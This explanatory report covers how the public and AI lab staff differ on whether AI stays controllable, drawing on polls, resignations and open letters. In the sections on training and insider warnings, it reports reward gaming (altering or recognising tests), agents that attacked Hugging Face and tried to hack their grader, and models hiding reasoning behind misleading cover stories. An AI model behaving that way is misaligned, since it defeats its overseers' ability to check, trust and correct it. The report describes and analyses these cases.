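# AI as a controllable tool or a technology escaping control: public perception and insider views

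## Who holds which view, and what "stopping" an AI can mean

Many people know artificial intelligence (AI) through chatbots, computer systems that answer what they type or say. People disagree about whether such systems will remain under human control as they grow more capable. On the tool view, AI systems have no goals of their own and stay under the control of those who make and use them. On the agent view, advanced AI systems will pursue goals and may resist or escape control. These views don't divide neatly between the general public and the people who build AI, although news coverage tends to attribute the tool view to the public and the agent view to the builders. Gallup (2026) found that Americans had become less positive about AI in 2026, and the builders disagree among themselves.

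Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (September 2026) describes two people with contrasting views of AI. One is a mid-career manager who has little time to experiment with AI, worries that it might threaten their job, and uses it mostly as a search engine and for help with emails and presentations. The other is a data scientist at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, who watches AI improve all day, sees it beat even the most optimistic expectations, and spends nights and weekends discussing with other enthusiasts whether it will cure cancer or destroy humankind. Both are sketches with no survey behind them, and Axios counts among the alarmed not only people who build AI but also people who merely use it "obsessively". The sketches still reflect a real difference, since the manager sees AI as a product while the data scientist sees the underlying technology.

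### Chatbots, models and agents

A model is the trained system that produces an AI product's answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment for policymakers by more than 100 independent experts, distinguishes the model GPT-5 from the product ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters for harmful content. A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time.

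A model is stored as a very large set of numbers called weights. Each weight sets the strength of a connection between two simple processing units, which are loosely inspired by the neurons of a brain. Anyone who has the file of weights and enough suitable chips can run the model, in one place or in many at once.

An algorithm, not a programmer, sets the network's weights. Developers first collect and clean huge amounts of text, images and other material, and then begin pretraining. They give the network billions or trillions of examples and a task, which for text is usually to predict the next fragment. When a prediction is wrong, the algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve similar predictions. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Predicting well across so much material requires the network to pick up grammar, facts and styles of argument.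 The result, called a "base model", has broad information but does not yet behave much like a helpful assistant.

Developers then refine the model through further training on chosen examples and through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and receives a score, and an algorithm shifts the weights toward whatever scored well. The score can reflect which of several answers people preferred, or it can come from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or a piece of code runs. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reinforcement learning is among the techniques driving the rapid gains in capability, but it has a known weakness: more capable models become better at "gaming" their rewards, even bypassing safety guardrails where cheating brings a higher score. A model can therefore score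 well without doing what the test's designer intended.

The dispute over control starts with how AI models are made. A programmer can point to the line of code that makes ordinary software do a given thing. Alex Mallen, who works on AI safety at the research organisation Redwood Research, described making AI models differently in Axios' *AI creators race to understand their creations* (2026): "you're sort of growing it." Developers therefore learn much of what a model does by giving it tasks and watching. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers and users intend.

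A model that only answers questions can do limited harm without a person to act on the answers. An AI agent is a model set up to pursue a task over many steps, using software and the internet with little supervision. The model proposes a step, such as opening a web page or running a program. Surrounding software carries out the step and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next one. For example, an agent with a payment card can buy the flights that a chatbot would only suggest.

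Companies also test or use unreleased models internally, meaning models they have not offered to the public. Axios noted that the large laboratories work with such models weeks before anyone else sees them and have early training data on future models months in advance. Some of the results become public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had stood for more than 150 years. Mills reported that unreleased models were also behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had given agents a coding test, with no customer chatting with them, and they targeted Hugging Face's systems instead.

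Closing a chat window does not stop the model, which usually runs on a company's servers, where the same weights serve many other people at the same time. Those weights may also run agents or power a customer service chatbot that another firm sells under its own name. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its maker cannot recall it.

### The public, AI experts and lab staff

Surveys and news reports on AI draw on three groups: the public, AI experts, and lab staff. The public means adults in general, though most of this evidence comes from American adults. AI experts are researchers and professionals across the field, most of whom do not work at frontier companies. Lab staff work for the companies that build frontier models. Surveys and reports often merge experts with lab staff, and writers call both "insiders", though the word properly applies only to lab staff.

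The most cited comparison of public and expert views, Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), groups academics, students and company employees together as "AI experts". Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 experts in the second half of 2024. To find the experts, researchers identified 8,377 people who had presented or published at any of 21 AI conferences, from large academic meetings to summits on AI in finance and on language software in health care. Twelve percent responded. Of the respondents, 66 percent worked at a college or university and 40 percent were students. Only 21 percent worked for a private company of any kind, and Pew did not report how many of these built frontier models. Pew also warned that the answers represent only the experts who gave them.

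By April 2026 these people were being called insiders. Rossi (2026) points out in *When experts and the public see AI differently* that Stanford University's annual AI Index used the comparison. The Next Web's coverage of the index, *Stanford’s annual AI report finds a widening gap between AI insiders* (2026), then described a gulf "between those building AI and those living with it", with the builders as the optimists. Seven months later Mills wrote of "insiders" who doubted that anyone could control the most advanced models, but he meant people close to the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. Because the two articles describe different people, they are not evidence that insiders swung from hope to dread within the year.

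Other surveys come closer to sampling lab staff, to varying degrees. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly panel called LEAP. At its launch in June 2025, its experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Only 20 of the industry members, about 6 percent of all the experts, worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or the chipmaker Nvidia. The panel also has 60 superforecasters, people whose past predictions were measured as unusually accurate. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) recruited their industry group from the organisations behind frontier models and reported its results separately from those of economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. Their study is therefore a better guide to the views of lab staff than either Pew's experts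 or the LEAP panel as a whole, though its questions concern growth and jobs and leave out whether anyone can control the systems.

The confusion can also overstate alarm. In an article about worry within the laboratories, Fortune (2026) cited a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical respondent saw some chance of human extinction from AI, and a July 2026 letter from more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies. The survey polled machine learning researchers, a much broader population than the letter's signatories. The letter is limited evidence about lab staff because its signatories chose themselves, and their number does not show what the other employees think.

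Lab staff also disagree. TechSpot (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while those at Anthropic understood the stakes but felt they had to race anyway. This is one person's account, and he had just left Anthropic in protest. But Mills, who had more than two dozen sources, also found that some thought researchers would find a way to control the most advanced models, while others thought companies should stop training new ones.

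### Four meanings of "stopping it"

The claim that people can always stop an AI covers at least four acts. Different people carry out each one, and each leaves different things running afterwards.

A user can end a conversation, which stops the model from responding there but doesn't change its weights or what it is doing for other users.

A company withdraws a model when it stops offering it to customers, whether in its own chatbot or through the connections that other firms use. The company may still keep the files and use the model itself, as it could with a model it never released. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have debated keeping future frontier models for internal use only, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

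An operator, meaning whoever is running an agent, such as a company or a single engineer, can halt it partway through a task, for instance by ending the program or cutting off its access to other computers. The model stays available for other tasks. Halting the agent does not undo what it has already done, such as sending a message or copying a file.

A society can halt development if a government, or several governments by agreement, forbids or suspends the training of more capable models. Existing models would keep running unless the rule also covered them. A single company's decision to pause its own training is narrower, because its competitors remain free to continue. Fortune reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps toward such a pause.

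These meanings of "stopping" are easily confused in political debate. In the week of Coxon's resignation, Axios reported, Representative Ted Lieu renewed his push for an AI "kill switch", which ordinarily suggests shutting down a system already in operation. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a moratorium on data centres and a ban on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), was arranging a briefing for senators. A ban on building future systems would not stop an agent that is already misbehaving, and a switch for that agent would not stop the next model from being trained.

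People who hold the agent view warn of loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct, contain or stop an AI system. An agent that ignores one instruction is still under control in this sense if its operator can shut it down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for cases with "no clear path to regaining control".

### The positions and where they part

Four positions recur in the dispute. The everyday view is that AI is a product like other software, which a user can close and a company can take off the market. Some staff at AI labs say that AI's capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to control it. Some experts argue, on technical or historical grounds, that AI will remain a tool people can control, however powerful it becomes. Critics of the industry see the warnings as marketing, because a company that calls its product dangerous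 also advertises how powerful it is.

These positions overlap more than the disputes between their holders suggest. A person can regard AI as a tool and still fear it greatly, as people fear other tools in the wrong hands. A warning can be true even if it helps a company's sales. Word choice can also confuse these questions, as it did when the press described incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic as "escapes". The Washington Post's editorial writers objected that the word "suggests the existence of an actor that wanted out", in a passage quoted in Transformer's *A secret AI framework won’t work*. They preferred "lab leak", which places the responsibility on those who failed to prevent it. Their objection concerns blame and motive, so someone could accept it in full and still think that the companies are losing the ability to contain what they make.

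Four questions underlie the debate. The first is whether the public or lab staff are more worried. If the public is already afraid, it is wrong to describe experts as trying to wake a complacent population, although people may fear quite different things. The second is whether lab staff see progress that others cannot. They have earlier access to new models, and outsiders know little about the systems that companies use only internally, but early access does not guarantee good judgement about where the technology is heading. The third is whether people can switch an AI system off. The answer may differ for each of the four acts, and two people who seem to contradict each other may be talking about different ones. The fourth is why the groups judge the risk differently. Axios points to daily experience, which leaves the manager puzzled by the alarm and convinces the data scientist that the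 danger is real. Experience alone cannot explain why some experts who know the technology well expect control to hold, or why people who have seen the same frontier models at work disagree about whether to train the next one.

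## How the public pictures AI and what it fears

People form their everyday view of AI by using it. A chatbot is an app or a website with its maker's name on it, often with a free version and a paid one. It does nothing until someone types or speaks, and it stops answering when that person closes the window. It also makes mistakes, sometimes in a very confident tone. Someone who knows AI in this form has good reason to class it with other software.

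Habit is not the only reason to see AI as a controllable tool. People build the machines that run a chatbot, pay for the electricity and decide what the system may connect to. Because a company chose to release it and a user chose to rely on it, there is somebody to sue or regulate if it harms someone. A user can see this without understanding the technology, much as a driver can stop a car without understanding its engine. It is also hard to believe that a system that makes up book titles could outwit the company that made it.

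This reasoning applies better to a chatbot than to an agent, which takes many steps after the first instruction. The point about mistakes is also weaker than it looks, because an unreliable system with access to a company's bank account can do damage without outwitting anyone.

People seem to assign blame much as we would expect if they saw AI as a tool. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 815 Americans with no background in computer science several short scenarios. In one, a student uses an AI system's answer to a maths problem and gets it wrong. In another, a restaurant's chatbot gives false information about allergies and a customer has a life-threatening reaction. Participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system from most responsible (1) to least responsible (3). The average ranks were about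 1.8 for the user, 2.0 for the developer or deployer and 2.2 for the AI system. The order was the same among the 97 people who went on to read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. The scenarios favoured this result, because in most of them a person acted on the system's output without checking it. The participants also came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and were younger than the general population.

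### An idea older than chatbots

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". In his 1950 paper on machine intelligence, Alan Turing replied that machines often surprised him, and he proposed building one that could learn.

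The computer industry later turned Lovelace's point into a sales message. In the late 1950s, researchers at IBM wrote programs that played checkers and proved geometry theorems, which attracted press coverage. Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier write in their histories of AI that shareholders asked why the company was paying for such work, while its marketing staff found that talk of "electronic brains" frightened customers. Around 1960, IBM ended its AI programme and began telling the public that computers could only do what people told them to.

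Some computer scientists held the same view sincerely. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that learning machines might act too fast for people to correct them. Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in *Science* that a machine "does not possess a will". But Samuel's program had learned to play checkers better than he did, and he could specify how it would improve without knowing which moves it would end up choosing.

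IBM's message was accurate for most software of the time, such as payroll programs, but it does not fit modern AI models, whose weights come from training. It is hard to know how much the message shaped what people believe now, but many still describe AI in its terms.

### What people think happens inside a chatbot

In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults to say in their own words which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *What do Americans think AI is?*). Chatbots were the most common answer, with about three in ten people mentioning them in general or naming a particular brand. Only 8 percent mentioned robots or science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*.

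In the same survey, 51 percent of adults did not use chatbots at all. Many of them must know chatbots mainly by reputation, since 87 percent of adults had heard at least a little about them. Other surveys count AI use differently, which changes how common it appears. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a July 2026 survey of 5,154 US adults in which 72 percent had used at least one major AI tool, a figure that includes people who tried one once and gave up.

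In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 US adults on what they knew about chatbots. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a post on the education researcher Punya Mishra's blog, reanalysed the full published data. 86 percent of respondents correctly chose the answer that a chatbot writes and answers questions with text, but far fewer could say how it does so.

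Forty-five percent of the survey's respondents thought an AI system responds to a prompt by "looking up the exact answer in a database", 21 percent thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6 percent believed a human in the background writes each answer. Only 28 percent chose the answer scored as correct, that the system uses learned patterns to guess which words should come next. Asked how AI systems learn to write, 39 percent correctly said the systems read huge amounts of text, while 33 percent thought programmers wrote down rules.

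These mistakes affect how people think about control. If a chatbot looked up its answers or followed a script, a person would have put every answer there, and somebody should have removed the bad ones. The chatbot could do little that nobody had planned. A person who pictures it this way will find the agent view strange, and will probably expect the maker to be able to correct any fault once someone reports it.

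The quiz was a rough measure, though. Many chatbots now search the web before composing a reply, so the people who chose the database were partly right. The "correct" answer is incomplete, because developers train models further after they have learned to predict text. Knowing that answer also need not lead people to the agent view, since someone who learns that a chatbot guesses the next word may decide it is a glorified autocomplete and worry less.

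Regular use of chatbots does little to correct these ideas. In the Searchlight data, 27 percent of regular users knew what a chatbot does when it responds, compared with 28 percent of all respondents. Users were also slightly less likely than non-users to know that "hallucination" means an AI making things up (49 percent against 52 percent). Frequent users did know more about how AI systems learn. A year later, Rutgers researchers found a similar pattern when they asked people to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Daily users got 49 percent right and the whole sample 48 percent, about what guessing would produce if everyone had to answer. Yet 82 percent of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59 percent of all adults. Regular use seems to make people feel that they understand the technology, whether or not they do.

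### Fear of AI, and fear of people who use it

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, released on 30 September 2026, 73 percent of US adults were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned, while 25 percent were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

Quinnipiac also asked which of two dangers concerned people more. Fifty-two percent chose AI "being used by humans to do harm to humanity", and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing harm to humanity. The 73 percent may therefore include people who regard AI as a tool, because the question about survival did not specify how AI might threaten it. Someone who pictured a terrorist using AI to design a virus could have answered "very concerned". The second question separates the two fears better, but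 it made people pick one, and some of the 52 percent may fear agents nearly as much.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026), which came closer to asking about agents alone, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Together with Quinnipiac's result, this suggests that fear of autonomous AI is widespread but is the main fear for only about a third of adults.

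Politico's poll used stronger language, asking about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Public First, a London polling company, surveyed 2,064 US adults online between 13 and 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 percent said this was "almost certain", 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. Press reports rounded the 63 percent total up to two-thirds. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reported that another 22 percent saw a very small risk or none. The headline overstates the result, because fewer than four in ten adults put the risk higher than moderate, and the poll did not define "moderate", which might mean one chance in three to one person and one in a hundred to another.

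The poll's timing may also have affected its results, because it began just after Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and a long essay in which Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called for a slowdown. Reading dramatic material can shift answers of this kind. Hou and colleagues gave 97 people articles on catastrophic risk, and after a single session the readers came away with a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. The evidence on whether the articles also made them more worried about losing control of AI was inconclusive.

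But much of the unease predated September. When Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives, 55 percent said harm and 34 percent said good. In September, after half a year of alarming news, the figures were almost the same, at 53 percent and 34 percent. The March poll reached 1,397 adults by telephone and had a margin of error of 3.3 points, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, so the two-point change means little.

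YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 percent. New evidence about the technology should have moved both groups if it were the only cause, so politics probably explains some of the difference, as it seems to in the Rutgers surveys. There, the share of Democrats confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56 to 44 percent between late 2024 and the summer of 2026, while the share of Republicans rose from 45 to 56 percent.

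### Distrust of the companies

Much of the fear concerns the people in charge of AI. In September, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 percent who had none. Three percent trusted them a lot. Gallup found that 27 percent of Americans trusted businesses in general "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025.

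In May, CBS News and YouGov asked 2,064 adults what AI companies and developers were trying to encourage people to use AI for (CBS News, 2026). Seventy-eight percent said the companies wanted to give themselves more power, and the same share said they wanted to replace human workers. Majorities also saw beneficial aims, such as scientific and medical advances (71 percent) and making tasks easier (68 percent).

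This distrust fits the view of AI as a tool. People who think companies will use AI to cut jobs and gain power worry about what a tool's owners will do with it, and the remedy is to restrain the owners. Large majorities want such restraints. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent opposed it.

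People may think AI executives are sincere about the technology's dangers and still not trust them to deal with those dangers. In the Politico poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity believe it, while 26 percent thought such statements were marketing.

### Slowing down or stopping

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and many would accept a pause, but how many depends heavily on the choices a pollster offers. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports results from its February survey. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) covers a similar question that the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, put to 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. Politico and Quinnipiac asked what should happen next.

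| Poll | Date (2026) | Choices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | AI is advancing too quickly, at about the right pace, or too slowly | 63%, 19%, 2% (16% not sure) |
| Politico and Public First | 13–15 September | Pause because AI is "good enough", or continue because of the benefits | 48%, 31% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | AI is developing too quickly, at about the right pace, or too slowly | 64%, about 25%, 8% |
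| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September | Four options, including stopping until safety can be evaluated, and slowing down | 30% stop, 47% slow down |

The Pew and AP-NORC results are almost the same, although they are seven months apart and much alarming news came out in between. This is further evidence that the public was uneasy about AI before the September warnings.

Politico found much more support for a pause than Quinnipiac did, most likely because it offered no middle option. When Quinnipiac included slowing down as an option, it was the most popular answer. CBS also concluded, in the headline of its September report, that Americans want to slow development "but not stop it". Even the 30 percent in the Quinnipiac poll who chose to stop wanted a temporary halt, until somebody could evaluate the safety of powerful systems.

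Democrats and Republicans both lean towards caution on AI, though Democrats do so more strongly. AP-NORC found that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. In the Politico poll, 58 percent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 44 percent of Donald Trump's favoured a pause. Trump has dismissed warnings about existential risk, so many of his supporters disagree with him on this.

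### Whether the public thinks AI can be switched off

None of these answers shows whether people believe that someone could turn off an advanced AI, and pollsters seldom ask. Field (2025) put the question to AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. The closest question for the public is in the study by Hou and colleagues, which asked how far people agreed that, once AI systems become advanced enough, humans "may no longer be able to turn them off".

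The researchers combined the answers with those to two other statements, one about AI acting in ways nobody fully understands and one about harms humans may be unable to control. They reported only the average for all three, which was lower than the average for three other statements the same people had rated before reading anything. The earlier statements were generally milder. One was that humans may come to rely too much on AI for important decisions. People may therefore find it easier to believe in over-reliance than in a machine nobody can stop, but the combined score cannot show how many think the off switch will fail.

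In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A survey by the research group Rethink Priorities found that 59 percent of Americans agreed. The group's *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined the reasons that those who disagreed gave in their own words. The most common reason was that other problems mattered more. 23.4 percent rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and only 8.8 percent said AI would pose no threat because humans would control it.

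Some people who gave those other answers may still be confident that humans can control AI. People often don't state beliefs that seem obvious to them, so someone who assumes AI can always be turned off might just say that extinction is far-fetched. Judging from how people picture chatbots and whom they blame for harm, it is reasonable to guess that some of the public assumes this, but no poll has shown that most people do.

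Other answers suggest less confidence. AP-NORC found that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the US government to keep AI under human control. This shows that few people take human control for granted, but it is unclear whether they think that control is secure or slipping away.

People can favour a pause in AI development without having any opinion on whether an engineer could halt a misbehaving agent, so support for a pause isn't evidence that they think AI can be controlled. They can also favour a pause without expecting one. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults, found that people supported a pause even though they saw the development of advanced AI as inevitable. Bryson Gillette conducted the survey for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI.

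### Using a technology one fears

Many people fear AI and also use it in everyday life. The clearest evidence comes from Britain, where Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults online in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK*. Seventy-seven percent agreed that they felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of AI chatbots, and 70 percent that they felt worried about the potential risks. Those figures add up to 147 percent, so at least 47 percent must have agreed with both.

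The sample leaned toward people who are comfortable online, so the true share of enthusiasts is probably lower. Nearly 93 percent of respondents had used a chatbot, compared with 58 percent in Britain according to a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC. Still, the survey shows how much people can rely on AI while worrying about it. Most respondents trusted chatbots at least somewhat for accurate information on subjects such as health, elections and the law. Of those who used one at least weekly, 64 percent did so "very often" for practical tasks such as writing text or looking up facts, and 31 percent also used one for personal or emotional support.

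Using AI doesn't seem to remove worry about it in the United States either. Rutgers found that 48 percent of daily AI users were worried about it, compared with half of all adults.

Part of the explanation is that people are answering questions about different things. The British survey covered chatbots, which most respondents had used, while Quinnipiac asked about "future AI systems". A person can find today's chatbots useful for writing a cover letter and worry about the systems of ten years from now without contradicting themselves. The same is true of a person who expects AI to help them but harm others, by taking jobs in another trade or giving criminals a new weapon.

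Giving up a chatbot would also do very little about the danger. One cancelled subscription does not slow a laboratory, and the person who cancels loses a useful product. Many workers can't freely make that choice, since 31 percent of employed adults in the Rutgers survey said their job required them to use AI. The truck driver Ron Theusch, whom the Associated Press interviewed for Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), brought up *The Terminator* and its killer robots, though his main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job. He said of AI's development, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Someone who feels that way may tell a pollster that they are very concerned without changing anything in their daily life.

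People act on their fears in one respect, by limiting the jobs they would give to AI. A CBS News poll analysis of which tasks AI should do instead of people found Americans comfortable with AI proofreading a text or searching online, but less comfortable with it diagnosing an illness, doing their taxes or driving their taxi. In the Rutgers survey, fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision, without human supervision, on matters such as hiring, loans or parole, while 34 percent would let it assist with hiring as long as a person decided. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, said that "using a tool and trusting it fully are two different things."

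## The warning from inside the labs

Some of the people who build frontier models think AI's capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to control it. They worry more about the models companies will train in the next few years than about today's chatbots. They have made this argument in essays, open letters, interviews and social media posts. Its main steps have changed little, though the warnings have become more urgent.

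### The argument

The argument starts with the speed of progress. Amodei wrote in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could hardly write a sensible line of code four years earlier, but by then wrote most of the code at the big AI companies. He described similar gains in biology, physics and mathematics.

Fast progress is more worrying because training does not reliably produce models that do what their makers want. Reinforcement learning rewards a cheat that the scoring missed just as it rewards an honest success. Suppose a developer asks a model to repair a program and scores the result by running some tests. The model can pass by repairing the program, but also by altering the tests or writing code that recognises them and returns the expected answers. If nobody notices, training makes similar cheating more likely. More capable models are better at finding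 such shortcuts.

In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents tried to hack into the "grader" that scored their work, according to Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Developers can correct cheating when they find it, but lab staff worry that they miss some of it and that a model that has learned to cheat on tests may also cheat in other work.

Developers check a model mainly by testing its behaviour, reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, and asking people to judge its work. Each check can weaken as models improve. Tests are informative only if a model behaves the same way in real use, but Coxon said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an interview he gave after resigning, that models recognising tests is now "a daily fact of working with these AIs". Written reasoning helps only if it reflects what led to the answer, and Mills's sources said the most advanced internal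 models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story". People can judge only work they understand, so their review becomes less reliable when a model does mathematics that few people can follow.

A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave worse outside it, but its good results are weaker evidence of safety, because a dangerous model could get the same scores as a safe one.

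AI also helps to build its own successors. If each new model further speeds up the research that leads to the next, progress can accelerate without more human researchers. Amodei wrote that this process, called recursive self-improvement, was starting across the industry and had made AI advance "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026. Experiments still take time and large numbers of chips, which limits the process. AI can speed up safety research too, but it probably speeds up capability research more, because it is easier to test whether code runs than whether a model is trustworthy.

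Companies could respond by slowing down, but each has a reason not to go first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared their position to a game in which two players would both do better if both cooperated, yet each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. A company that pauses alone may lose customers and investors, and a less careful rival may reach the most powerful systems first. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted a January 2026 passage in which Amodei called AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation would find it very hard to restrain at all.

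The comparison is only partly accurate. An executive who expected the race to end in disaster would gain nothing by winning it, and would gladly stop if everyone else verifiably did the same. Much therefore depends on whether companies can check that their rivals have stopped.

The argument so far leads only to loss of control. To kill everyone, a system would also need the means to do it and something that led it to use them. On the means, Coxon predicted "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and gain real power and resources. To explain what might lead a system to use them, people who hold the agent view usually rely on instrumental convergence, the argument that systems with very different goals would share sub-goals such as staying in operation. A system could then harm people because they were in its way, without hating them. This part of the argument has the least evidence behind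 it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a better score, and Amodei himself notes that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

### Earlier warnings

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google to speak freely about the risks of AI. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Hinton put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent. The same month, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk. The statement called the risk a global priority but did not commit their companies to any changes.

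A year later, insiders were criticizing the companies themselves. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn". They wrote that confidentiality agreements kept staff from raising concerns, and asked for protection from retaliation and anonymous ways to reach boards and regulators. Six of the 13 withheld their names.

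Also in June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed that spring, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays totaling about 165 pages. He extended the trends in computing power and algorithms and concluded that by 2027 AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher. Companies could then, he argued, run millions of copies and fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. He thought that perhaps a few hundred people, mostly in San Francisco and the AI labs, understood what was coming. He wanted the United States to secure its labs and stay ahead of China rather than slow down.

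In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described a child who is afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom and turns on the light to find only clothes on a chair. With AI, he wrote, people who turn on the light find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". One of his examples was software that researchers at OpenAI trained in 2016 to play a boat-racing game. Instead of finishing the race, it learned to circle endlessly, catching fire and hitting the same targets for points. This example shows that a system can maximize its score in ways nobody intended, but not that the system is anything like a creature.

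In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei warned that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). He also criticised people who thought about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way" and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. At that point he still thought it untenable to stop AI development or even slow it substantially, since authoritarian countries would carry on. In February, Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team, warning that "the world is in peril".

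The Hugging Face attack made many lab staff willing to endorse a slowdown publicly. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, employees of several frontier companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier* shows 1,134 signatories that day, 267 of them anonymous. The number later passed 1,300.

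The signatories wanted the means to slow AI development if it ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They were not asking for an immediate slowdown, and a person could sign while thinking one might never be needed. OpenAI's endorsement, reprinted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, was also conditional. The company expected that "at some point in the future" AI might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a podcast that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden" against its new abilities.

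### Coxon's resignation

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He was leaving the industry altogether, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

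Coxon had spent a total of three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, but only the last four months at Anthropic, Axios found. Some coverage got this wrong, including the headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), which referred to what he saw in three years "at the lab". This makes him sound like an Anthropic veteran, when most of his experience of frontier research came from OpenAI.

According to Stanciuc's summary, he complained that the safety work at both companies could not withstand the pressure on it, though he did not accuse either of faking it. In his view, researchers saw the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought "excessive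 paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped people at Anthropic justify pushing ahead. His testimony is mainly about incentives and his colleagues' beliefs, and he revealed no specific wrongdoing at Anthropic that an investigator could check.

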